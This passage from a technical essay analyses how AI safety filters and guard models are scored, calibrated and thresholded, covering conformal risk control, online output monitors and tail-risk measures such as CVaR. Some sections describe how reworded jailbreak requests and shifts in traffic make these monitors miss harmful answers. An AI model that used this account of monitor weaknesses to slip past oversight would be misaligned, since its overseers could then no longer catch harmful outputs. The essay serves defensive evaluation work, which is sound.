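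The proof is short. Let k be the cost-based threshold c / (c + s), and scale the costs so that c + s = 2. A false alarm then costs 2k and a miss costs 2(1 − k). A harmful text with score p passes whenever k is above p, so its average loss over all values of k is:

integral from p to 1 of 2(1 − k) dk = (1 − p)²

The filter blocks a harmless text with score p whenever k is below p, so its average loss is:

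integral from 0 to p of 2k dk = p²

These are the two possible terms of the Brier score. The result holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, because the calculation uses only the threshold and the actual outcomes.

The weak point for safety filters is the assumption that costs are uniformly distributed. Half of the average comes from values of k above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. A miss is at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm in only 4.8% of the range. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues themselves warn that a uniform distribution may be unrealistic in many situations.

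They also show that which detector is better can depend on how the developer sets the threshold. In their example, model A ranks texts better than model B, with an AUROC of 0.791 compared with 0.671, but A's scores are poor estimates of probability.

| How the developer sets the threshold | Expected loss with A | Expected loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the cost-based threshold | 0.328 | 0.231 |
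| By flagging a share of texts that depends on the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The last method uses only the order of the scores. Its exact rule would be impractical for a chatbot, because it would flag 95% of traffic if a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm. But developers can still set thresholds from the order alone. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, did not need calibrated scores to set a threshold that flagged 0.1% of a collection of conversations. A developer who sets thresholds this way can choose the detector that ranks better, but cannot add up uncalibrated scores to estimate the number of misses.

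*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) suggests two alternatives to the Brier score, which weights all decision thresholds evenly. The first is log loss, which weights the loss at each threshold k by 1 / (k(1 − k)). This weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, 22 at 4.8% and about 1,000 at 0.1%, so log loss gives more influence to cases where one kind of error is much worse than the other, in either direction. The second is to average only over a plausible range of thresholds.

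A developer who was sure that a miss was between 10 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm would average over thresholds from 1% to 9.1%. A harmful text with a score of 0.2 would add nothing to this average, because the filter would block it at every threshold in the range. The same text adds a heavy penalty of 0.64 to the ordinary Brier score. The restricted average seems the better choice for a safety filter, although it still depends on the severity weights.

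### How well guard models are calibrated

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on 12 data sets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. Several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%, which was higher than their accuracy justified.

On prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures describe the same prompts, most of the ECE must therefore come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would still work well on these prompts, but an error count estimated from the scores would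 be far too high.

Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. One guard, a version of Mistral trained for the HarmBench test, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.0% on answers from Qwen and 30.1% on answers from Solar. A company that replaces its chatbot's model may therefore have to recalibrate its filter, even if the filter and the users stay the same.

Liu and colleagues tried to repair the scores without retraining the guards. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score by a constant T:

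log-odds of the new score = log-odds of the old score / T

A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5 without changing the order of the scores or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. The researchers chose T on one small data set, XSTest, and applied it to the others. Average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine guards, but by only 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

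Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. It then divides the probability of each label by the probability that label received for the empty input, and rescales the results. This lowered average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, again by a few points at most, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

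WildGuard assigns a 99.5% probability of "safe" to an input containing only a space. The correction treats this tendency as bias and removes it by multiplying the odds of "unsafe" by about 200. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.3% to 0.1% on a set of harmful requests, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data. The tendency may be partly correct, since most ordinary inputs are safe, and removing it is a mistake in a service where harm is rare.

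A small change in T can greatly change the estimated number of misses. In the example with 990,000 low-scoring responses, a T of 1.14 would raise a score of 0.0001 to about 0.0003 and correct the count, but it would only lower a score of 0.9 to 0.87. A data set with a few hundred prompts, many of them harmful, can't determine T precisely enough for very low scores, and a T that suits high scores may not suit low ones.

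Newer guards have been better calibrated on benchmarks. The label-only guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an average ECE of 8.75% for their guard, LLaDA-Guard, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then converts the ratio into a score, instead of predicting a label from the text.

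Lek and colleagues also measure overconfident errors, the share of texts that a guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. This is useful because it includes harmful texts with scores below 0.1, which a 4.8% threshold might let through. But it is a share of all texts, so 297 confident misses in a million responses would amount to only 0.03%. A difference of that size would go unnoticed when comparing guards whose ECEs differ by five percentage points.

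The conversion from ratio to score in LLaDA-Guard assumes that harmful and harmless texts are equally common, and Lek and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of each. In real traffic the score needs a correction for the base rate:

odds of harm in traffic = odds from the score × (base rate in traffic / (1 − base rate in traffic))

If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 × 1/999, or a probability of about 0.9%. A developer who wanted to block responses with at least a 4.8% chance of being harmful would need to set the threshold at 0.98 on the original scale. A threshold of 0.048 would block a huge number of harmless responses. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless texts in traffic each resemble their counterparts in the test data. Any guard calibrated on a half-harmful benchmark needs a similar adjustment.

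### Harmful requests and harmful answers

A developer has to know which event a probability describes before using it in these formulas. For a filter that reads only the prompt, p should be the chance that the model's answer will be harmful. Many detectors instead estimate the chance that the request is harmful, which can be very different.

Suppose one prompt has a 90% chance of being a harmful request, but the model complies with such requests 1% of the time. Another has a 20% chance of being harmful, and the model complies with such requests half the time. If only harmful requests lead to harmful answers, the chances of a harmful answer are 0.9% and 10%. With a threshold of 4.8% for that chance, the filter should pass the first prompt and block the second. A filter that ranked prompts by their probability of harmful intent would block the first one sooner.

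This kind of reversal explains the wasteful filter from the second section, where 27 of 100 reworded harmful requests succeeded. After rewording, the intent score that Luo and colleagues used still separated harmful from harmless prompts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.803, but its AUROC for separating successful from failed attacks was only 0.220.

At the 5% false-alarm setting, the filter therefore blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. At a nominal 10%, it blocked 80.8% of the failed attacks and 29.6% of the successful ones. Recalibrating the score couldn't fix this imbalance, which came from how the score ranked the prompts. Temperature scaling, for example, leaves that ranking unchanged.

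The new score used the same internal features of the model and was trained on whether attacks succeeded. Its AUROC for predicting success was 0.930 on requests it had not seen in training, 0.875 on a kind of rewording left out of training, and 0.725 on a separate collection of attacks. Information about whether an attack will succeed is therefore available before the model answers, but a score trained on one set of attacks may perform much worse on others.

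The evidence also depends on the judge. A second model judge counted only 14 of the 27 successes as harmful. With these labels, the intent score's AUROC for success was still 0.220, while the new score's fell to 0.883. A probability of success is also specific to one model. The same 100 reworded requests succeeded 70% of the time against Mistral and 10% against Qwen, so a score calibrated for one model would predict the wrong number of successes for another.

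Filters that read responses can also confuse the two events. When Liu and colleagues replaced every response with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank responses an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. A blank response is harmless after either kind of prompt, so Llama Guard 3 was partly scoring the prompt.

### Forecasting harm from the first words

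A model's first words are strong evidence of whether it will comply, so a filter that reads them can stop a harmful answer before the user sees most of it. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that estimates the probability that an unfinished answer will end up unsafe. The filter uses the prompt and the probabilities the model assigned to its 50 most likely choices at each of the first steps (typically ten).

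To create training targets, the researchers stopped a model after a few steps and let it finish the answer 16 times. Their judge model, CalibEval, labelled each finished answer, and the target was the share labelled unsafe, so 4 unsafe answers out of 16 gave a target of 0.25. This target comes close to the probability needed for expected residual risk because it concerns the answer rather than the request and allows for different answers to the same prompt.

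Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on all nine combinations of three chatbot models and three data sets. Compared with the best of 13 other methods, it reduced the average Brier score by 79.6%, from 0.142 to 0.029, and the average ECE by 71.9%, from 13.1% to 3.7%. They claim in the abstract that ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine combinations, but in one of them another method, ShieldHead, had a slightly lower ECE (9.4% versus 9.9%).

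These gains partly reflect how the researchers set up the comparison. They trained ProbGuard to predict CalibEval's verdicts on continuations and scored every method against those verdicts. Many of the rivals were built to classify the text they are given, not to forecast how it will continue. The Brier score here also compares predictions with the share of unsafe continuations rather than with outcomes of 0 or 1. If half the continuations are unsafe, a perfect forecast scores 0 on this version and 0.25 on the ordinary one, so the figures can't be compared with Brier scores from other papers.

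The judge's errors are a more serious problem for setting a threshold. On one data set, CalibEval flagged 94.4% of unsafe answers and 5.8% of safe ones. If its error rates are the same everywhere, an unfinished answer that is certain to turn out safe would have an average target of 5.8%. That is above the 4.8% threshold for c = 1 and s = 20, so a filter that matched its targets perfectly would block every answer. The error rates probably vary, and some safe answers may never be flagged. However, an ECE measured against CalibEval's verdicts can't reveal the problem.

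Using only 16 continuations per target also adds noise. If an answer had a 1% chance of becoming unsafe, its target would be zero 85% of the time and 6.25% or higher the rest of the time. ProbGuard can still learn to predict 1% because it trains on many similar cases and the targets are right on average. Targets based on 16 continuations led to a different safe or unsafe decision than targets based on 128 in 3.6% of cases. That is good enough for probabilities near 50%, but it is little evidence of accuracy near zero, the range that determines how much harm passes in ordinary traffic.

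### When the traffic changes

Even a detector with the right target can lose its calibration when prompts differ from those it was trained on. Luo and colleagues trained a score for harmful intent on one collection of prompts and tested it unchanged on others. They also measured F1 with the original threshold of 0.5 and with a threshold chosen from a labelled sample of the new prompts.

| Prompts | AUROC | ECE | F1, original threshold | F1, new threshold |
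|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 0.985 | 4.5% | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Translated and back to English | 0.987 | 4.1% | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 20.3% | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Translated into Chinese | 0.802 | 24.7% | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| WildJailbreak attacks and harmless lookalikes | 0.850 | 36.6% | 0.559 | 0.664 |

On WildJailbreak, the score still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones, but its ECE was about eight times as high as on the original collection. At the original threshold, F1 fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Moving the threshold recovered some of the loss, so the detector's score still contained useful information that the old threshold did not use. A developer who tracked only AUROC would have underestimated how much worse the detector performed.

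The researchers also tried Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of each score by one constant and adds another. They fitted both constants on the original collection, where the ECE fell from 4.5% to 0.9%. The correction used no labels from WildJailbreak but raised F1 there to 0.667, close to the 0.678 achievable with the best possible threshold. However, the same correction made calibration worse under another change in traffic. On the prompts translated out of English and back, the ECE rose from 4.1% to 17.1%, although the detector had needed no correction there.

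No such correction works once the scores no longer rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. When Luo and colleagues encoded both kinds of prompt so that the words were unreadable, AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. The best calibrated score is then the base rate for every prompt, which would give the right expected number of harmful prompts but no way to decide which ones to block.

A detector's scores may not look any different when this happens. Luo and colleagues cite a case in which safety classifiers fell from an AUROC of 85% to chance level while their average confidence dropped by only 14%. People can cause the same failure by rewording requests until the score drops. In either case, a developer who relies on the sum of the scores would expect few misses, and would find the real ones only by having a judge read responses that the filter had passed.

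## Statistical guarantees on the average

A developer who distrusts a detector's probabilities can still use its scores to rank texts and set the threshold using a judge's labels. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses the threshold so that the expected loss on the next case stays at or below a target. The guarantee holds for any detector, even a poor one, but it covers only the average loss and applies only if new cases resemble the labelled ones.

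### Conformal risk control step by step

The developer starts with a calibration set of n exchanges from the service, each with a judge's verdict on its severity. (The name is standard, although the method leaves the detector's scores as they are and doesn't calibrate them in the previous section's sense.)

The next step is to define a loss for each exchange at each possible threshold. For expected residual risk, the loss is the severity of the response if it passes and zero if the filter blocks it. The loss must have a known maximum, B, and must never rise as the filter gets stricter. The severity loss meets the second condition because lowering the threshold can only block more responses. Adding a penalty for false alarms violates that condition, because a stricter filter raises more of them.

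For each candidate threshold, the developer then calculates a corrected average:

corrected average = (sum of the n losses + B) / (n + 1)

The method picks the highest threshold at which this figure is no larger than the target. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for losses between 0 and 1.

As a made-up example, suppose a judge has labelled 499 exchanges, the maximum severity is 20, and the target is 0.1 units of harm per response.

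| Threshold | Total harm that passes | Plain average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62 | 0.124 | 0.164 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 0.056 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.018 | 0.058 |

The plain average would allow a threshold of 0.5, but the corrected average requires 0.3.

The added B is the largest possible loss, used in place of the next exchange's unknown loss. Suppose someone already knew that loss and picked the highest threshold at which the average over all 500 exchanges was at most 0.1. If each of the 500 was equally likely to be the one that came last, the expected loss of the last one at that threshold would be at most 0.1. The developer's threshold is never higher than this one, because the developer assumes a loss of 20 where the true loss may be smaller. A lower threshold makes the filter stricter, which can't increase the loss, so the expected loss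 at the developer's threshold is also at most 0.1.

The guarantee holds even if the detector's scores are not probabilities. If the detector reported the square of every score, a threshold of 0.3 would become 0.09 and the filter would block the same responses. With a poor detector, though, the threshold that keeps harm below the target may also block a large share of harmless responses.

Severe harms are hard to cover because the number of labelled exchanges needed grows with the maximum loss. Filters A and B from the second section each left 0.0005 units of harm per response, and an extreme harm counted as 100,000 units. Even if no harm passed in the calibration set, the corrected average would be 100,000 / (n + 1), so guaranteeing a target of 0.0005 would take about 200 million labelled exchanges. Capping severity at 20 would reduce that to about 40,000, but the guarantee would then leave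 out nearly all the harm from an extreme response.

### New cases must resemble the calibration cases

The claim that each of the 500 exchanges is equally likely to come last relies on exchangeability, which means that every order of the exchanges is equally probable. Nobody could then tell from their contents which one was new. Random draws from one unchanging stream of traffic are exchangeable.

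The guarantee assumes that the calibration data resemble the prompts and responses the filter will handle in use. Prompts written by testers do not meet this assumption, because users write different ones. A random sample of last month's traffic no longer meets it if a news event changes what people ask, or if the company replaces the chatbot's model and the same prompts get different answers. People who study the filter and reword their requests to get past it break the assumption deliberately. The guarantee also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge detects only half of the harmful responses that pass the filter, actual harm could be twice the target even if the other assumptions hold.

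### An average over calibration sets

Conformal risk control guarantees its target only on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the risk can exceed the target for any one set. Suppose the target is a miss rate of 10% and the calibration set contains 99 harmful responses. The corrected average is (misses + 1) / 100, so the method picks a threshold at which nine of the 99 pass. If the scores have no ties, the true miss rate at that threshold averages 10% over all possible sets. But it is above 10% for about 46% of the sets, and above 15% for about 6% of them. The developer has only one calibration set, and if it gives a threshold that is too high, the filter applies that threshold to every response it screens.

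A stronger guarantee limits how often this happens:

P(true risk at the chosen threshold ≤ target) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the share of calibration sets for which the developer will accept a bad threshold. With δ at 5%, the filter in the example could miss only four of the 99 harmful responses instead of nine. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the stronger guarantee when a single violation has serious consequences and there are enough labelled cases.

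Learn Then Test, another method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, provides this kind of guarantee. It treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis that the risk is above the target, and calculates how probable losses as low as those observed would be if the hypothesis were true. The developer may use any threshold for which that probability is small enough. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the developer either divides δ among them or tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. The loss doesn't have to fall as the filter gets stricter, so this method also works for a total loss that includes false alarms.

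The number of labels depends on how the developer calculates the upper limit on the risk. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compares three ways. The simplest, Hoeffding's bound, ignores how much the losses vary:

upper limit = average loss + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With δ at 10% and no losses in the calibration set, Hoeffding's bound needs about 15,000 cases to give an upper limit of 1%. The empirical Bernstein bound needs about 700 because it takes the observed variance into account. The difference matters for safety filters because losses vary little when nearly all of them are zero. Kotte tested both bounds and a third method, based on betting against the hypothesis that the risk is too high, on 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target. Hoeffding's bound certified 51, Bernstein's 72 and the betting method 80. None of the certified combinations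 exceeded its target on test data in the main run. The tasks were extracting names, filling in forms and answering questions, so the results are weak evidence of how many safety filters would qualify.

### Prompt Risk Control

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to choosing a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before each user's request. Others had already applied related methods to language models, but Zollo and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used them for prompting.

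The developer supplies candidate prompts, a loss such as a toxicity score, and labelled examples. The method returns the candidates whose upper limit on risk is below the target, if there are any. The developer can then choose the most helpful of these using the same data. In the paper's example, an organization combines five instructions with five sample dialogues to make 25 candidates. It keeps each candidate only if it can be 95% confident that the 80th percentile of toxicity is at most 0.125. A filter developer could use thresholds instead of prompts as the candidates.

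Zollo and colleagues set limits on several measures of loss besides the mean. They use Learn Then Test for the mean. For the others, they first put an upper limit on the whole quantile function, which gives the loss at each percentile. From that they can calculate limits on the median, on a high percentile (value at risk), or on the average loss in the worst share of cases (conditional value at risk). They can also calculate limits on measures of inequality, such as the difference in median loss between male and female users. A filter could have a low average loss and still let through far more harm in one language than in another, which a limit on group differences would reveal.

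The basic method requires independent samples from the traffic the system will face. Zollo and colleagues extend it to covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of losses for a given input stays the same. Their example is a hospital that has notes with good summaries from another hospital, but no summaries for its own recent notes. The extension combines the labelled old examples with the unlabelled new ones.

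For a chatbot, this could cover a seasonal rise in questions about fireworks, but not a new model that answers those questions differently. Even the basic guarantee assumes that a company providing the model over the internet doesn't change it without telling the developer.

### Stopping an answer while the model writes it

Schirmer and colleagues use conformal risk control to decide when to interrupt an answer. A separate model, the verifier, scores the text after each step, and the system raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. The loss is 1 if an alarm occurs anywhere in a safe answer, so the guarantee limits false alarms per answer. A limit per step would be much weaker, since a 1% false-alarm rate at each of 20 steps could trigger alarms in up to 20% of safe answers.

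*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news item about the paper, calls the system CRC Monitor. It compares CRC Monitor's results at a false-alarm limit of 20% with those of e-valuator, a more complex method that analyses the whole history of scores.

| Test | Failures caught, CRC Monitor | Failures caught, e-valuator | Average point of alarm, CRC Monitor | Average point of alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
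| Maths, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The last two rows show results for detecting harmful content. In both, false alarms stayed within the limit, but CRC Monitor missed about 0.5% of the harmful outputs in FineHarm and 68% of the harmful conversations in the Red Teaming data. The verifier for FineHarm had been trained on similar examples, while the one for Red Teaming was the general-purpose Llama Guard. A guarantee on false alarms therefore does not limit the harm that remains.

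Schirmer and colleagues also describe a version that guarantees a limit on the miss rate, and they know of no other monitor for language models that does this. They tested it only on maths problems, where a low limit on misses led to many false alarms. This version also needs many examples of failure. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 0.1% would take at least 999 harmful responses, even if the filter caught all of them.

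*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) corrects a language model's answer as the model writes it. A guard model checks each claim, usually about a sentence long. If the claim looks too risky, the system deletes it and the language model tries again. Kang and colleagues then use hypothesis tests, as in Learn Then Test, to certify settings that keep the average risk below a target.

They tested the system on two Llama models, using harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench with added strings of text designed to defeat refusals. The measured risk was below the target of 0.10 in every setting they evaluated. The system took about seven seconds per answer, or less than five when it stored intermediate calculations. Generating ten answers and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds and left a higher risk.

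These tests measure risk by the guard model's own estimate that an answer is unsafe. An unsafe answer that the guard mistakes for safe therefore passes the check and also counts as low risk in the evaluation. Showing that the 0.10 figure reflects actual harm would require a separate judge. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the classifier's quality.

Kang and colleagues also word their main theorem more strongly than their proof supports. They state that the risk of an answer stays below a limit with probability 1 − δ, but their proof limits only the average risk. Suppose 8% of answers had a risk of 1 and the rest had a risk of 0. The average would be 0.08, which satisfies a limit of 0.10, but 8% of answers would exceed that limit, so the theorem as worded would be false for a δ of 5%. They report neither δ nor the size of the calibration set for their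 experiments, so readers can't check how much confidence the results justify.

### When no threshold can meet the target

Some targets are out of reach unless the system withholds a large share of its outputs. Kotte considers targets for the average loss among delivered outputs and proves a minimum for the share, q, that any method must withhold. Let μ be the average loss before filtering, α the target and M the largest possible loss. The delivered outputs account for at most α × (1 − q) of μ, and the withheld ones for at most M × q. Therefore μ ≤ α(1 − q) + Mq, which rearranges to:

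q ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, 27 of 100 reworded requests led to harmful answers. Even a perfect filter would have to block at least 24 of the 100 to bring the harmful share of those that pass to 5% or less. The filter they tested blocked more than that, but the harmful share remained far above 5%.

In ordinary traffic the minimum is much smaller. If 1% of responses are harmful and the target is 0.1%, a perfect filter could meet it by blocking 0.9% of responses. The formula is therefore most useful for services that attract many attacks, and for ruling out a target before anyone pays for labels. It can't show that a particular detector can meet the target without blocking too many responses.

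Kotte also tested what happens when the data change. In 16 tests that set a threshold on one data set and applied it to another, the average loss of delivered outputs exceeded the 10% target 14 times. Adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold after each observed loss, also failed in 14 of the 16 tests at every step size tried. But these tests were hard, because average losses on the new data were 40% or more before filtering, and any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the outputs to meet the target. When Kotte instead split data sets by date or source document, a fixed threshold failed in 15 of 25 cases and the adaptive method in only one.

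A monitor that observed the loss on every output, including withheld ones, had no violations in the same 16 tests. Kotte proves that if the data can change arbitrarily, a method that sees losses only on delivered outputs can't guarantee the target if it delivers anything. The problem arises with the first delivery, which the method must make before it has seen any loss under the new conditions.

A filter that reads responses could meet this requirement, because a judge can read the responses it blocks. A filter that reads only prompts blocks them before the model answers, so the developer would have to generate the missing answers privately. In both cases the judge would have to keep up with the traffic, and the small labelled samples that services normally use would not be enough.

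### From one response to a whole deployment

A small average risk can still produce a lot of harm in a large service. If 0.1% of responses are both harmful and delivered, a service that gives a million responses a day delivers 1,000 harmful ones a day on average. To average no more than one a year, it would need a rate of about one in 365 million. Conformal risk control would need about 365 million labelled exchanges to guarantee that rate, even if none of them contained a miss.

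The chance of setting at least one bad threshold also grows with each recalibration. If a company recalibrates its filter every week with δ at 5%, the true risk could be above the target for an average of 2.6 weeks a year. To keep the chance of even one such week in a year below 5%, the company would need to set δ to about 0.1% each time, which would require more labels.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of a specified harmful event by α or more. A second threshold, A_safe, limits the increase over the whole deployment, compared with a system that always withholds its answers.

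A low α does not ensure that the total stays below A_safe. Suppose α is 0.001 and the system releases 10,000 answers, each of which passes the check but raises the log-odds of an event by just under α. If the increases add up, the total is almost 10, which multiplies the odds of the event by about 22,000. A one-in-a-million probability would rise to about 2%.

The paper therefore treats the limit on the full run as a separate condition that developers must check or assume. For a deployment of fixed length, they could divide that limit evenly among the answers. If A_safe is 1 and there are 10,000 answers, each could add at most 0.0001. Developers could instead track the risk already used, which would leave more room for a valuable but risky answer. But a busy first week might then use up the limit and force the system to withhold almost every later answer. The paper leaves the design of such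 schemes to future work.

Some harm also comes from a sequence of responses, none of which is harmful by itself. The paper's example is a mental-health chatbot that makes healthy users vulnerable over many turns. A judge who read each turn separately might rate them all zero for severity, which would make the expected residual risk per response zero.

The paper gives a reason to think such an outcome is unlikely to happen by accident: the guardrail would have to make many errors in the same direction. If serious harm to 100 users took 100 errors with each, and each error had a 1% chance, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ if the errors were independent. The paper presents this only as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence. A guardrail that misses gradual manipulation in one conversation will probably miss it in similar ones, so the true probability could be far higher.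 Labelling whole conversations, as in the Red Teaming data that Schirmer and colleagues used, would let a judge see harm build up over several turns, but the developer would have fewer cases for calibration and each would take longer to read.

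## Why an average can hide extreme harm

A service can keep its average harm below a guaranteed limit and still run a high risk of disaster. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which draws examples from nuclear safety, calls the common definition of risk as probability times consequence misleading, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever probability times consequence is the same for both. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to list scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage, and to plot how likely the damage is to reach each level or worse. They define risk as the whole curve, of which the expected value is only the mean.

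The invented filters A and B each leave a mean of 500 units of harm a day, but their curves are very different. The table gives the average number of harmful responses that pass each filter in a year.

| Severity | Pass filter A | Pass filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 19,164 | 112,968 |
| 20 or more | 914 | 3,468 |
| 100,000 | 1.46 | 0.0365 |

A is better at the two lower levels, but it lets through 40 times as many extreme responses. If extreme misses happen independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−1.46), or about 77%, with A and 1 − e^(−0.0365), or about 4%, with B. A company that could not survive one extreme miss should choose B, although both filters have an expected harm of 182,500 units a year.

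### Value at risk and CVaR

Two measures from finance describe the bad end of the curve. Value at risk (VaR) at 95% is the smallest loss that the total stays at or below in at least 95% of cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 95%, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. With a year of operation as the case, the figures are:

| Harm per year | Filter A | Filter B |
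|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 182,500 | 182,500 |
| VaR at 95% | 436,500 | 178,850 |
| CVaR at 95% | about 480,000 | about 252,000 |

For B, the minor and serious harms add up to 490 × 365 = 178,850 units a year, ignoring their small random variation. About 96% of years have no extreme miss, so the VaR is also 178,850. The worst 5% of years include every year with an extreme miss. They have an average of 0.0365 / 0.05 = 0.73 extreme misses each, which adds 73,000 units to the CVaR. For A, the worst 5% of years all have at least four extreme misses.

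If an extreme harm were a thousand times worse, B's CVaR would rise but its VaR would stay at 178,850, because VaR doesn't depend on the size of harms beyond its cut-off.

The result also depends on what counts as a case. If each response is a case, the filters tie again. Far fewer than 5% of responses are harmful, so the worst 5% contain all the harm, and the CVaR is 0.0005 / 0.05 = 0.01 units for both. The CVaR differs only when it covers a much smaller share of responses. In the worst one in a million, the average harm is about 420 units with A and 30 with B.

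Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions in 1999 for what they called a coherent risk measure:

- A system that always does at least as much harm as another can't have a lower risk.
- Adding a fixed loss raises the risk by that amount.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- The risk of two systems together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR can break the last condition. Two independent services that use filter B have a VaR of 178,850 each, or 357,700 in total. But the chance that at least one of them has an extreme miss in a year is 7%, so their joint VaR is 457,700. CVaR meets the condition here, since the joint CVaR is about 463,000, less than the 503,700 sum of the separate CVaRs. Expected harm also meets all four conditions, so coherence is a reason to prefer CVaR to VaR, but not to expected harm.

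### Tails measured in language models

The difference between A and B is invented. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, looked for similar differences among eleven language models. Each model answered 901 socially sensitive prompts once, and three judge models rated the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable facts. The researchers turned the ratings into a harm score h between 0 and 1 for each of the four dimensions, then combined them:

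cumulative log-risk = −sum over the four dimensions of log(1 − h)

A score of 0.5 on one dimension adds 0.69, and a score of 0.99 adds 4.6. The CVaR at 95% is the average log-risk on each model's worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of the 901. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 |
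| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a higher CVaR, the kind of reversal we would expect from Kaplan and Garrick's objection. However, the 95% intervals for the two CVaRs overlap (3.30 to 4.25 for Claude and 3.15 to 3.83 for Gemini), so the reversal may be due to the choice of prompts. The eleven models otherwise rank in the same order on both measures.

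The published CVaRs do not support the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their exposure to tail risk. No two models with means within 10% of each other differ by more than 13% in CVaR. gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures, although the paper presents them as a pair whose order changes when CVaR replaces the mean. The interval for the difference between their CVaRs also includes zero.

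SHARP is therefore weak evidence that averages mislead in practice, at least for this kind of prompt. It is even weaker evidence about responses as rare as one in 100 million, because its tail consists of the worst 45 answers out of 901.

The size of a tail also depends heavily on the severity scale. On the log scale, Llama 3.1 405B has a CVaR 2.4 times as high as Gemini 1.5 Pro's. On a scale from 0 to 1 for the same combined harm, their CVaRs are 0.998 and 0.962, a gap of 4%. Abhishek and colleagues treat their scores as ordinal, which gives no basis for preferring either comparison. CVaR therefore needs severity weights on a ratio scale, as the mean does.

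### Keeping CVaR below a limit

Conformal methods can control CVaR as well as the mean. Zollo and colleagues bound CVaR when choosing system prompts, and *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does the same when choosing a detector threshold.

For each calibration prompt, the model writes a set of candidate answers. A detector scores the answers for toxicity, and human raters do so too. The loss at a given threshold is the worst human rating among the answers that score below it, so a stricter threshold can never increase the loss. The method estimates the CVaR of these losses across prompts and adds a margin for sampling error:

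upper limit = estimated CVaR + z × standard error

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. The method selects the highest threshold for which the upper limit is below the target at that threshold and at every lower one. In use, the system generates answers until one scores below the threshold.

Chen, Shen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts with a Llama 2 model, using 6,000 to set the threshold and the rest to check it. CVaR met the target at every setting they report, for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts. But they used a toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and a deliberately biased version of the same classifier as the detector. The test shows that the calculation can correct a biased detector, but not how well it would work with real human ratings.

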